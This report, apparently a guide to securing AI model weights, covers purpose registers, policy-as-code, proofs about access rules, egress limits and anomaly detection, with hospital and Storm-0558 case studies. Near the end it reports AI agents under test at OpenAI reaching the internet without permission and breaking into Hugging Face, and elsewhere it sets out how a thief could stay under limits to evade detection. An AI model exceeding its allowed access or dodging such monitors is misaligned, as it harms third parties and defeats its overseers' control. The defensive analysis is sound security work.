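The headline result of over 94% depends heavily on repeat accesses. Most accesses in the log were by someone who had opened the same record before, and the method accepted the earlier access as an explanation. When Fabbri and LeFevre counted only each user's first access to each record, their basic explanations covered about 11% of those accesses. Accepting repeats is also risky, because if an employee opens a record improperly on Monday, the method will treat that as an explanation for opening it again on Tuesday.

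The test for false explanations mixed the real log with a fake one of the same size, which paired users and patients at random. With the first set of records and broad groups, over 90% of the accesses that the method explained were real. Adding the laboratory, medication and radiology records lowered this to 66%, or about one fake access explained for every two real ones, because the extra data made it easier to connect almost anyone to almost any patient.

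Even this test was fairly easy. An employee who snoops on a colleague or a neighbour doesn't choose a patient at random, and may well work in the group that treats that patient. The test also counted every access in the real log as correct, although some may have been improper. The study shows that ordinary records can supply a reason for most accesses, but not that it was the real reason.

A 94% success rate, if it held for the whole week, would also leave about 270,000 unexplained accesses to review. Many would be innocent, since the departments with the most unexplained accesses included anesthesiology and a nursing team that helped with intravenous lines throughout the hospital.

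### Applying the method to model weights

The example laboratory has records that could serve the same purpose as appointments. For a research load, the job number leads to the scheduler's record, which leads to an experiment ticket naming the researcher, the model and the test. For a serving load, the scheduler's record leads to a release record showing that the company had approved that version, and to a record of why the company needed another copy, such as rising demand or a broken machine. A restart should follow a recorded failure, and a checkpoint should belong to a training run that is under way.

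The laboratory can approve most purposes in advance and use the other records to check them, because engineers schedule most jobs that load weights or write the rules that trigger those jobs. This is harder for a hospital, where nobody can predict which patients will arrive at the emergency department.

An experiment ticket is weaker evidence of legitimate access than a hospital appointment, because researchers usually write their own tickets. Patients and clerks create many of a hospital's appointments, so a doctor who wants to snoop can't always produce one. A thief could open a ticket in the morning and cite it that night to justify reading the weights, so a ticket should count as a reason only if a second person approved it before the session began.

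The hospital method also worked because most users had no connection with most patients. Only about 0.03% of possible user-patient pairs appeared in the log. At the laboratory, nearly everyone in research works on the same main model, so a researcher's link to that model explains almost nothing. The records need to show the reason for the particular job, including why it ran that night on those machines.

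Citing repeat access also fails to establish why the weights were read. The laboratory loads its main model 300 times a day, so after the first morning, every load could be explained by an earlier one. The laboratory should drop repeat access as an explanation.

### When exceptions become routine

No register will cover every case. If the serving system fails at 3 a.m., an engineer may need to load the model on machines the register doesn't list. For urgent cases like this, the laboratory grants emergency access outside the normal rules and reviews it afterwards.

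Hospitals have long had difficulty establishing why staff read patient records. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a hospital whose staff could override the normal limits on access to these records. Staff used the override too often, and in too many parts of the hospital, for it to count as an exception. Many of the reasons they gave were uninformative or came from a preset list, and the log was large, so auditing it for misuse was infeasible.

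The problem may extend beyond one hospital. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a review of methods for monitoring hospital staff, cites a Norwegian study in which staff authorized their own access to about half of 100,000 patient records. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* simulated overrides in a fictional large hospital and concluded that reviewing them all would be infeasible and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job.

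Rostad and Edsberg found that the better reasons for overrides still showed what staff needed and how the normal rules could provide it. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, a 2009 doctoral thesis, proposed using hospitals' existing records of how care is delivered to fit access rules to that work.

The example laboratory could apply the same lesson by making each emergency access expire within hours and name an incident ticket, which the reviewer would check the next working day. If the same kind of emergency happened three times in a quarter, the owner would have to fix the cause or propose a proper register entry. The laboratory should not create a standing purpose called "emergency", because emergency sessions would then match the register and nobody would notice if their number grew from 40 a quarter to 4,000.

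### Following up the 300 unexplained sessions

In the invented example, 29,580 of the quarter's 29,880 access sessions, about 99%, match the register. The other 300 need investigating, which is between three and four on an average day. At an assumed 30 minutes each, the work takes 150 hours a quarter, which one person could do alongside other duties.

Follow-up resolves 288 of the 300. In 160 cases, an entry had expired while an approved project was still running. In another 90, a team had started using machines or jobs without updating the register, although an approved ticket described the work. The remaining 38, about three a week, were emergency accesses with genuine incident tickets.

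These numbers depend on what the reviewer accepts as an answer. The example assumes that the reviewer needs a record from before the session, or an incident record that a separate monitoring system created at the time. If a reply from the owner saying "yes, that was us" were enough, the laboratory would again be relying on typed reasons, now written by someone who knows that a reviewer is asking.

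For the other 12 sessions, nobody can produce such a record. Some may be careless experiments by people who didn't open a ticket. They are only 0.04% of the total, but each could have produced a complete copy of the model. In a hospital, one unexplained access usually exposes one patient's record, so a few are more tolerable there. The laboratory should keep the 12 sessions open and report them separately, because rounding would hide them in the 99% match rate.

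### An approved job that also copies the weights

The register works least well when a job does its approved work and also something else. For example, an engineer might alter the nightly evaluation job so that it also sends the weights to another machine.

The approach of Tschantz and colleagues distinguishes loading the weights from copying them. Loading is part of the plan for evaluation because the tests can't run without it. Copying doesn't change the scores, so it is redundant for evaluation and serves some other purpose. A reviewer who asks only why the job read the weights will get a true and satisfactory answer, so the reviewer also has to ask why the weights were copied elsewhere.

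The engineer might say that the copy was a local cache to make the next night's tests start faster, which would make it useful for evaluation after all. The register can establish in advance whether such a copy is allowed, and the invented entry forbids saving weights elsewhere. If the team wants a cache, it has to ask for one, and the cache is then added to the list of places that hold the weights.

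A more careful thief might schedule an extra, mildly useful evaluation and steal the weights while it runs. Even the loading of the weights may then have happened because of the theft. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not work well when someone pursues two purposes at once. In their example, a traveller from Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and a lecture in Washington. He could drive to either, but has time for both only if he flies. Each flight then depends on both events, and it is unclear who should pay for which.

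The register reveals the copy if the job reads the model from storage twice, which exceeds the approved volume, or saves a second copy to storage, which the entry forbids. It does not reveal a copy sent straight from the job's memory, and that session is counted among the 29,580 that match.

To catch that copy, the laboratory could add a limit on outgoing data to the entry and check network records against that limit. Test scores take up little space, so the limit might be 100 MB a night. A thief who stayed within it would need 8,000 nights, or about 22 years, to send out 800 GB. The limit would be useless for a conversion job, whose approved purpose is to write a complete second copy of the model. For conversion, the laboratory has to check where the copy went and who can read it there.

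## Access rules written as code

The purpose register lets the laboratory identify unapproved loads afterwards. If engineers rewrite its entries as rules that a computer can apply, the weight store can also block those loads. RAND's controls for model weights include restricting access by role, but a rule can also check the purpose, date and destination of a load.

A policy-as-code check applies a written rule to one request or log record and returns a result, such as allow, deny or flag for review. It also records which version of the rule it used. Programmers often write such rules into an application's code. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) points out that the rules are then easy to get wrong, and that an auditor has to read the application to find out who can do what. With "policies as code", the rules sit in separate files, and the application calls another program for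 each decision. A reviewer can then read the laboratory's rules without reading the weight store's software.

### One rule and three sessions

The register entry for the nightly evaluation job could become this rule:

```
Rule EVAL-1, version 4
PERMIT  example-lab/evaluation/nightly
TO      read the main model
WHEN    the job type is "standard tests"
AND     the date is no later than 31 December
AND     every receiving machine is in rack 12 or rack 13
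```

The table shows three invented sessions in which this identity asks to read the main model.

| Date | Job type | Receiving machines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November | Standard tests | Rack 12 | Allow (EVAL-1, version 4) |
| 15 November | Standard tests | Racks 12 and 31 | Deny, because no rule permits rack 31 |
| 4 January | Standard tests | Rack 13 | Deny, because the rule has expired |

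The store takes these facts from the signed credential and the scheduler, not from the job itself. The check denies the sessions on 15 November and 4 January but does not determine whether the cause was a theft or an out-of-date register entry.

Because the result includes the version number, adding rack 31 in version 5 the next day would not excuse the session on 15 November.

### Open Policy Agent and Cedar

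Open Policy Agent is a widely used open-source program that makes these decisions from rules written in a language called Rego. Amazon Web Services has released an open-source alternative called Cedar. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation accepted Cedar at its entry level, Sandbox, in October 2025.

Cedar's designers kept the language simple enough for a computer to analyse what a set of rules allows, which is a better reason to consider it than its speed. Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS, found Cedar 43 to 81 times faster than Rego on three example applications. That difference would hardly matter to a laboratory that checked each access session once, for a total of 332 checks a day.

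Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any rule that permits it. The laboratory could forbid all transfers of weights to machines outside its own data centres, and an engineer who later wrote a rule that permitted too much could not accidentally undo the ban.

*How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error, which could weaken that ban. Ignoring a permit can at worst cause a request to be wrongly refused, but ignoring a ban may allow another rule to let the request through. For example, if the ban depends on the location of each receiving machine and the scheduler has no location for the machines in a new building, transfers to those machines could escape the ban. Cedar's validator catches most such errors before a rule takes effect, but the laboratory would still have to write the ban so that a missing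 location counts as outside.

Cedar returns only allow or deny. The laboratory could produce flags by running a second set of rules over the log and treating each denial as a flag.

### Blocking a load or reviewing it later

A blocking check runs before the store releases the weights, and a review check runs on the log afterwards. Both can use the same rule, but their mistakes have very different consequences.

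If the example laboratory had enforced its register with blocking checks, it would have refused the quarter's 300 unexplained sessions. Follow-up showed that 288 of them were legitimate, so those refusals would have stopped approved or urgent work, including 38 emergency accesses. Wrongly refusing a restart would be especially expensive, because 16,000 processors would stand idle until someone fixed the rule. But the store would also have refused the 12 sessions that nobody could explain, before they could produce a copy. Wrongful refusals would probably become less common, since owners would renew their entries more promptly if their jobs stopped working.

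A review check that flags an honest session takes up about 30 minutes of a reviewer's time. If the check misses a theft, or detects it only the next morning, the laboratory has lost control of the model.

The choice between blocking a request and reviewing it later also depends on when the facts become available. The identity, model, date and destination are available before the store releases anything, so those conditions suit a blocking check. Only a later review can establish whether the job ran its tests and saved the scores. Volume becomes known during the session, so the store could cut the session off after 50,000 pieces, but this would also stop a legitimate job that had to request a few pieces twice. A cautious laboratory would run each new rule as a review check for a few weeks, correct the mismatches it found, and then start blocking. Emergency access would need a separate route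 that worked even when the rules refused the request.

Both kinds of check find only breaches of a written rule. Sessions that obey every rule but look unusual require statistical detection.

### Proving what a set of rules allows

Engineers usually test access rules by trying individual requests, such as Alice opening a particular document. A laboratory with hundreds of identities, machines and jobs can try only a small fraction of the possible combinations. Zelkova, a tool AWS built for its own access rules, analyzes every possible request at once. *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (All Things Distributed, 2019) explains that Zelkova translates the rules into mathematical statements and proves things about them, whereas other tools look for suspicious patterns.

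In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues illustrate the method with a university course. One set of rules lets students read the exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Another set lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova can prove that the second set allows everything the first does. It also allows much more, because "everybody" includes people outside the university, who can read the answers and the class roster. An administrator who tested only whether students could open the answers would find that they couldn't, and would miss the access given to outsiders.

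For the example laboratory, suppose nine service identities should be able to read the main model. The proof would have three steps.

1. A program turns the rules into a formula. A request *r* is allowed if at least one permit matches it and no ban does, which gives allowed(*r*) = (*P*₁(*r*) or *P*₂(*r*) or …) and not (*B*₁(*r*) or *B*₂(*r*) or …), where the *P*s are permits and the *B*s are bans.
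2. The program adds the conditions that would make a request improper. Here, *r* reads the main model, and its identity is not one of the nine.
3. A solver, which is software that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, searches for such a request. It may find one, which shows the engineers what to fix. It may prove that none exists. Or it may run out of time.

Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. When a solver runs out of time, Zelkova returns "unknown", which a report to directors should list as unproved.

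### "Cannot" and "did not"

If the proof succeeds, the laboratory can tell its board that no identity outside the group of nine can read the weights under the current rules. This is much stronger evidence than the log, which can show only that no such identity read them during one quarter, in the places that produce usable records. An opening that nobody has used yet would not appear in the log. The proof covers requests that nobody has made, and it holds until someone changes the rules or the data they depend on.

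Some companies already need this kind of assurance. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes a software company that has to prove its own staff can never read customers' data. The company built an in-house tool for AWS access rules to help prove this.

The statement can still be false if the analysis misses a path to the weights. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the owner of a photo store grants access to another organisation's account, and that account's administrator passes the access on to a role called Ace. The store's own rules never mention Ace, so a tool that examined only those rules would wrongly report that Ace couldn't read the photos. The paper's tool models how permissions pass from one account to another, and it agreed with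 the real AWS system on all of about 1,500 test cases. Amazon uses it to list everyone who could reach highly sensitive customer data. A similar list for model weights would be useful even if nobody on it ever used their access.

The rules don't cover some other paths. A transfer from one machine's memory to another's never reaches the weight store, so the store's rules don't apply to it. The statement about identities would also remain true if the conversion service, one of the nine identities, gave the weights to an employee who has no right to them.

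The rules must also be enforced. If two of the ten places that hold readable copies of the weights never apply the rules, the proof covers only the other eight. The laboratory should report the number of places that apply the rules next to the claim. It should not assume that the log covers the same number, because a place can log accesses without blocking any.

A proof about access rules also depends on how people define its terms. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains that one of Zelkova's tests for whether a rule allows public access is whether it admits more than a set number of network addresses. Similarly, "no identity outside the group" remains true if the group grows from nine members to 90, so directors need to know how large the group is and who can add to it.

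The software that produces the proof may itself contain mistakes. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, warns that subtle errors in translating rules into logic can silently invalidate the results. SymCert addresses this by proving that the translation is correct, although it still relies on the solver. A demonstration tool built on it found possible mistakes in the rules of three of eight example applications. The sample is small, but it suggests that the rules deserve at least as much suspicion as the proof.

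Despite its title, the conference talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* was billed in its abstract as an argument that Zelkova's formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary" for access rules. That is a reasonable position when there are few rules, since two careful engineers could read 20 short rules in an afternoon. But they would have to reread them after every change, while a solver can repeat the proof in less than a second.

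The laboratory should keep comparing the proof with the log. If the log contains a read by an identity outside the group, the analysis missed a path, somebody bypassed the rules, or the rules were different at the time. Any of these would be more urgent than an ordinary unexplained session.

### Limits on outgoing data

A rule about who may read the weights can't prevent the nine approved identities from misusing their access. A limit on outgoing data can help, because it can be enforced by counting bytes, without anyone having to judge why the data is being sent.

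Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such a limit. The protections, introduced with the Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, include "egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold weights. Because the weights are so large, a low limit makes them slow to steal, and an attempt to send them faster is easier to notice. Anthropic called the controls preliminary and did not give the limits. In its announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, it said it expected the limits to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had significantly compromised its systems. To set up the controls, Anthropic also had to find out what data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks.

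The table shows how long a thief would need to send out the example laboratory's 800 GB model under three daily limits. The last column assumes the thief first compresses the weights by rounding each number from two bytes to half a byte, which shrinks the model to 200 GB with some loss of quality.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 800 GB | Time to send 200 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 100 GB a day | 8 days | 2 days |
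| 20 GB a day | 40 days | 10 days |
| 1 GB a day | 800 days | 200 days |

The laboratory has to set the daily limit high enough to let answers reach users. Suppose it chooses 20 GB a day and the answers take up 12 GB. A patient thief could send the other 8 GB every day without exceeding the limit, and would have the full model in 100 days or the compressed one in 25. Quarterly reviewers would have at least one chance to notice a 100-day theft, but a 25-day theft could start and finish between two reviews. The laboratory therefore needs a second rule for slow leakage, limiting the total sent to any one destination over several months, though a thief could weaken that rule by using many destinations.

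The limit must also apply to the environment as a whole. If the laboratory allowed each of 100 machines to send 1 GB a day, a thief who controlled them all could send 100 GB a day and finish copying the weights in 8 days. A network limit also can't stop someone from physically removing a disk.

A legitimate transfer of the model to a new data centre would use 40 days' allowance at once, so the laboratory would have to lift the limit for it. A thief who knew the schedule could try to send a second copy while the limit was lifted. The exception should therefore allow only 800 GB to one named destination, and end when the transfer does.

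Anthropic also said in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on "airgapped" networks, which have no connection to outside networks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that by May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and that it planned to isolate some of the systems that serve models soon.

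### Who changes the rules

A computer enforces an access rule as written, even if the rule is wrong. For example, an engineer might mean to permit racks 12 and 13 but type "rack 1*", where the asterisk stands for any characters. The rule now also permits racks 10 to 19 and 100 to 199. The store will allow a transfer to rack 150, and a review check that uses the same rule will approve it again the next day. The laboratory could accurately report that every session complied with the rule. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the rule with the register entry it came from.

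Exceptions can do similar damage more slowly. If the laboratory granted two a week and never removed any, it would have 104 after a year, and few people would know what access they allowed together. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it still needed to resolve and reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Each exception should be written as a rule with an owner and an end date, rather than made by switching off the check, so that the solver includes it in every proof.

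The people a rule constrains also have a motive to loosen it. An evaluation engineer who wants to use rack 31 could edit EVAL-1 and ask a teammate who would also benefit to approve the change. For the code repositories that hold weights and security systems, Anthropic requires cryptographic signatures on changes, additional reviews for some of them, and named teams responsible for critical parts. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. If AI agents work under the same access rules, the laboratory shouldn't let a model give the only approval for a change that would widen its own access.

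Solvers can help identify which rule changes need the closest review. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a tool that compares old and new rules and reports whether the new ones are equivalent, more permissive, less permissive, or a mixture. In its example, a programmer splits a photo-sharing rule into three simpler ones that look equivalent. The tool finds that owners can no longer see their own private photos, because a new ban on access to private files applies to them too. Barnett and colleagues describe a similar check at Amazon, which tests whether proposed changes to organisation-wide rules would allow access that nobody should have or block access that applications need.

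If the example laboratory made 120 rule changes in a quarter, directors would learn little from reading them all. They could sensibly hear about a change that

- adds an identity to the group that can read the main model, or gives an outside company access;
- raises or suspends the limit on outgoing data;
- switches a rule from blocking to review, or turns it off;
- extends an exception beyond 90 days;
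- alters who can approve rule changes.

In the invented quarter, the solver finds that 75 of the 120 changes allow nothing new. The head of security approves another 41, which add or extend ordinary projects within the existing group and limits. The remaining four go to the board: a tenth identity for the group, a two-day increase in the outgoing limit to supply a new data centre, and two exceptions extended beyond 90 days. The solver compares only the rules, so it would miss a check that someone had switched off or a new name on the list of approvers. The laboratory has to record those changes separately, in a log that the people who make them can't edit.

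## Anomaly detection and summaries of unusual access

If someone stole weights through an approved job and stayed within the job's limits, no rule would flag the theft. It would be among the 29,580 access sessions that match the example laboratory's purpose register. Anomaly detection looks for such cases by comparing each session with usual activity.

An anomaly is a departure from a stated baseline, which describes the access a reviewer expects. The laboratory has to state the baseline because no access is unusual in itself. For example, loading the main model at 2 a.m. is ordinary for the nightly evaluation job but unusual for a researcher who works office hours. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, contrasted anomaly detection with what he called policy detection, in which someone decides in advance what behaviour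 is undesirable. Policy-as-code checks are a form of policy detection.

An anomaly may break no rule, and a broken rule may involve no wrongdoing, as these invented sessions show.

| Session | Anomaly? | Breaks an access rule? | Wrongdoing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher loads the model 12 times in one day before a deadline, within the project's limit of 30 a week | Yes | No | No |
| The nightly evaluation runs as usual on 4 January, after its register entry has expired | No | Yes | No |
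| An engineer runs a routine, approved conversion, intending to sell the copy | No | No | Yes |
| A thief with a stolen credential loads the model onto a machine in rack 31 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither method would catch the engineer who plans to sell the copy, because the session looks like dozens of earlier ones.

### Baselines for identities, purposes and models

A baseline describes what a service identity normally does. For the nightly evaluation job, it covers the usual volume and machines, as well as the usual starting time of about 2 a.m., which the register entry leaves out. A load at noon would therefore stand out.

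The service that loads serving copies is harder to describe because its work rises and falls with demand. Its daily counts can reveal a large change but not a single extra load. Suppose it averages 200 loads a day and each load is independent. The daily count would then have a standard deviation of about 14, the square root of 200. A detector that flagged days more than three standard deviations above average would flag only counts above 242. On an average day, a thief's one extra load would bring the count to 201. Real demand varies more than this, so a real detector would be even less sensitive.

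A new project has no history, so the laboratory can compare it with other projects with the same kind of purpose. Suppose evaluation projects typically load the model ten times in their first week and send out a few megabytes of scores. A new evaluation project that loads it 28 times and sends out 90 MB would be unusual, even if its register entry allowed both.

A baseline for each model can flag a session that is normal for the service running it. For example, the conversion service reads models every day, so another conversion is normal for that service, but it is unusual for an old model that nobody has read for five months.

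Anomaly detectors often learn their baselines from recent logs, which may already include records of the theft. If a detector relearned its baseline every few days, a thief could read a different eighth of the model on each of eight nights, and those reads could become part of the expected pattern before the last night. The owner of each service should therefore approve changes to its baseline, and the laboratory should keep the old versions.

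Planned changes can also set off alarms. When the laboratory releases a new model, it may load twice as many serving copies as usual, from new identities onto new machines. Reviewers who expect many alarms that day may dismiss them all, and a thief who knows the release date could time the theft to match. It would be safer to write down the expected changes beforehand and flag any access that departs from them.

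### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Axelsson illustrated this with a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, the test will find that person but also flag about 100 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

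For access sessions, let *p* be the share that are thefts, *d* the chance that the detector flags a theft, and *f* the chance that it flags an innocent session. The chance that an alarm is right is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Axelsson applied the same formula to a small computer installation that produced a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 belonged to an intrusion. If the detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged 1 innocent record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be right. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%. But if the detector wrongly flagged 1 innocent record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be right. The false-alarm rate therefore matters far more than the detection rate. Axelsson acknowledged that he had assumed his probabilities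 rather than measured them.

The table applies this to the example laboratory's quarter.

| What the detector examines | Number in the quarter | Share wrongly flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log lines | 1.4 billion | 0.001% | 14,000 |
| Access sessions | 29,880 | 0.1% | 30 |

The detector that examines individual log lines makes mistakes at one hundredth of the rate of the one that examines sessions, yet raises more than 450 times as many false alarms. At 30 minutes each, its alarms would take 7,000 hours to investigate, enough to occupy about 14 people full time. Single lines would also give it little information for detecting theft, because a line recording one 16 MB read looks the same in a theft as in an ordinary load. Grouping the lines into sessions first reduces the investigation time to 15 hours.

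Suppose the quarter includes one real theft and the session detector has a 90% chance of catching it. We would then expect 0.9 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so each alarm has about a 3% chance of being correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 session in 33,000, which averages less than one a quarter. One theft a quarter is a pessimistic assumption. If thefts happened once in ten years, about 1 alarm in 1,300 would be correct.

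The detector could still be worth running, because it takes only 15 hours of work and gives a 90% chance of noticing a theft. The greater danger is that reviewers will stop taking the alarms seriously. Axelsson expected that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would learn to ignore them, even with enough time to investigate each one. He cited security lore that the best time to defeat a burglar alarm is during the day, when the staff are used to false alarms. The laboratory therefore can't assume that reviewers will recognise the one real alarm among 30, but it can plant tests to measure how often they miss one.

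### Fewer false alarms in a test at Dropbox

One way to reduce false alarms is to look for behaviour that an attack requires rather than everything unusual. In *Hopper*, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) used this approach to look for lateral movement in 15 months of logins between machines at Dropbox, a file-storage company. In lateral movement, an intruder who controls one employee's computer logs in to other machines until one of them gives access to something valuable.

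The log contained 784 million successful logins, most of which the researchers removed before looking for attacks. Many were by-products of printing, software updates and similar tasks, and didn't give anyone control of the other machine. Another 16 million came from about 30 automated routines that Dropbox's security team reviewed and approved for removal. This left 3.5 million logins. Flagging every login that took a route not used recently would still have produced more than 24,000 alarms, because employees join on-call rotations, return from long holidays and occasionally use obscure services.

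Hopper instead looks for a sequence of logins in which the user switches to another person's credentials and reaches a machine that the original user has not accessed recently. An intruder usually needs to do both, while an employee rarely has reason to. If the log clearly shows the switch, Hopper raises an alarm. If several people could have made a login, Hopper ranks the possible sequences by how rare they are and flags only the most suspicious, up to an average number per day that the company chooses.

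The researchers compared Hopper with the best earlier detector, which flags rare logins that don't fit a known pattern.

| Detector | Attacks detected, out of 327 | False alarms in 396 days |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 309 | 3,560 |
| Earlier detector, set to raise about as many false alarms | 156 | 3,556 |
| Earlier detector, set to detect as many attacks | 309 | 27,927 |

Hopper raised about nine false alarms a day, roughly an eighth as many as the earlier detector raised when it found the same number of attacks. But 326 of the 327 attacks were simulations that the researchers added to the log. The other was an exercise by Dropbox's red team, employees who act as intruders. Dropbox knew of no real lateral movement in the period, so without the simulations, about 1 alarm in 3,500 would have led to a known attack, the red team's exercise.

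Hopper missed 18 attacks. It missed nine because the company's records about a machine were wrong, for example about who owned it. In the other nine, the simulated intruder used only routes that the legitimate user had taken on at least three earlier days. Someone who copies an employee's habits closely enough will look normal to any detector that learns from those habits.

The laboratory could not simply install Hopper to watch its weights. Ho and colleagues assumed an intruder who moves between machines by hand. They also removed routine automated logins, but nearly all of the laboratory's weight accesses are routine and automated. The idea of working out what a theft requires still applies.

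A theft of weights has to put a readable copy somewhere new. Suppose that 900 of the quarter's sessions, or ten a day, send weights to a machine that has not held them in the past 30 days. Most are innocent, because the laboratory often replaces machines. An innocent session should also produce an expected result, such as a new serving copy answering requests or an evaluation saving its scores. If the laboratory flagged only those of the 900 sessions that produced no such result, the number might shrink to 30. But a thief could avoid the flag by running a real evaluation during the theft, so the laboratory would be accepting more missed thefts in exchange for fewer alarms.

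### How the State Department noticed Storm-0558

Comparing behaviour with a baseline can expose an intruder whose credentials look valid. In May and June 2023, a group known as Storm-0558 used forged Microsoft credentials to read email at 22 organisations. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the US State Department was the first victim to notice. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from that department alone.

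The department had written its own rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to analyse a log of mailbox access. Its security staff noticed anomalies on 15 June, and the rule produced several alerts the next day. The activity could have passed for normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before. Staff rated the alerts as moderate but investigated them anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day. Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had used an ordinary method such as stealing passwords, and discovered the forged credentials only on 26 June.

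According to *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online*, an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a federal agency saw mailbox accesses with valid user names but unexpected application identifiers. This meant that software the agency did not expect was reading users' mail. HealthITSecurity's *CISA Warns Critical Infrastructure of APT Actors Targeting Outlook Online* reports that enhanced logging had given the agency a baseline of normal activity for comparison.

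The same approach could help the example laboratory detect a forged credential for its nightly evaluation job. The credential would carry the right name, so a reviewer who compared only names would miss it, but the session might come from an unfamiliar machine, run at noon or have no matching job in the scheduler.

The case also shows how much detection depends on having the right log. The State Department could see the mailbox log only because it had paid for a premium licence. Microsoft normally kept such logs for 30 days, so although the earliest access it identified was on 15 May, the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier. If the laboratory deleted its weight logs after 30 days, an investigator who found a theft in June could not tell whether it had started in April.

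One success is weak evidence of how well such rules work in general. A busier organisation, or one that had been through a longer run of false alarms, might have ignored the same alert.

### How long an intrusion can stay in the log

A detector may find a theft too late. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides a recent measure of how long detection can take. AI agents being tested there reached the public internet without permission, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a technical report with a detailed timeline.

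| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | The agents reach an outside website |
| 11 to 13 July | The agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion by an unidentified attacker |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual account activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face's intrusion |

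About eleven and a half days passed between the first outside access and the alert, and OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face the next day. An early account on the legal news site Mondaq, based on press reports, gave the delay as roughly ten days because it counted from 9 July.

The alert on 19 July came from later activity inside OpenAI's systems, not from the intrusion into Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, the evidence might have stayed in the logs longer. Staff had investigated alerts on 27 June and 5 July. After the first, the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

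At the example laboratory, such a delay would give a thief time to send out the whole model under a limit of 100 GB a day, which takes eight days. Under the 20 GB limit, the thief could use the spare 8 GB a day to send 92 GB in that time, nearly half of a compressed copy. The laboratory should therefore record how long each anomaly went unnoticed as well as how many it found. It should also reopen a closed alarm when a new one involves the same identity or machine, because two alarms that seem harmless separately may be part of the same theft.

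### AI models as log readers

A language model can read far more of a log than people can, and can compare a session with tickets, code changes and messages that a simple detector can't interpret. Anthropic's roadmap includes a goal of moving towards an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027. The company would keep comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development activities and use AI to search them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. These activities would presumably include access to weights, since one of Anthropic's stated reasons for the goal is to prevent model theft.

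The goal was still open on 19 October 2026. The roadmap's list of updates to that date has no entry on its progress, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of completed, changed or retired goals, does not include it. Anthropic has set the same deadline for a system that would investigate, with little or no human involvement, attacks carried out through its products, starting with suspected cyberattacks on some of those products.

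The example laboratory could use a model more modestly, to sort the detector's alarms before people see them. Suppose the model dismisses 90% of false alarms and keeps 95% of real ones, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. False alarms would fall from 30 to 3. The chance of catching a theft would fall from 90% to 85.5% (90% of 95%), and an alarm that reached a person would have about a 22% chance of being real, up from 3%.

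Reviewers would probably take such alarms more seriously, but the chance of missing a theft would rise from 10% to 14.5%. The true figure could be higher, because the calculation doesn't account for the possibility that the model may be more likely to dismiss a theft that barely triggered the detector. Before letting a model dismiss alarms, the laboratory should have it sort several months of alarms alongside human reviewers and compare the results.

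### What a summary should contain

An anomaly summary is a short report of accesses that depart from an expected pattern, grouped for follow-up. It needs enough figures for a reader to judge both the findings and the effort behind them. The table shows an example for the invented quarter.

| Item | Invented entry | What the reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions examined | 29,880 | The total from which the anomalies came |
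| Coverage | 8 of the 10 places that hold readable copies | Where a theft could leave no usable record |
| Anomalies | 30 sessions, in 6 groups | How much was unusual |
| Explained | 27, each with a record from the time | How many anomalies reviewers resolved |
| Open | 3, the oldest 41 days old | What still needs an answer |
| Unexplained sessions still open | 12, including those 3 | The total number of open cases |
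| Longest delay before review | 6 days | How far a theft could get before anyone looked |
| Changes of method | Threshold raised at the start of the quarter | Whether the counts are comparable with earlier ones |

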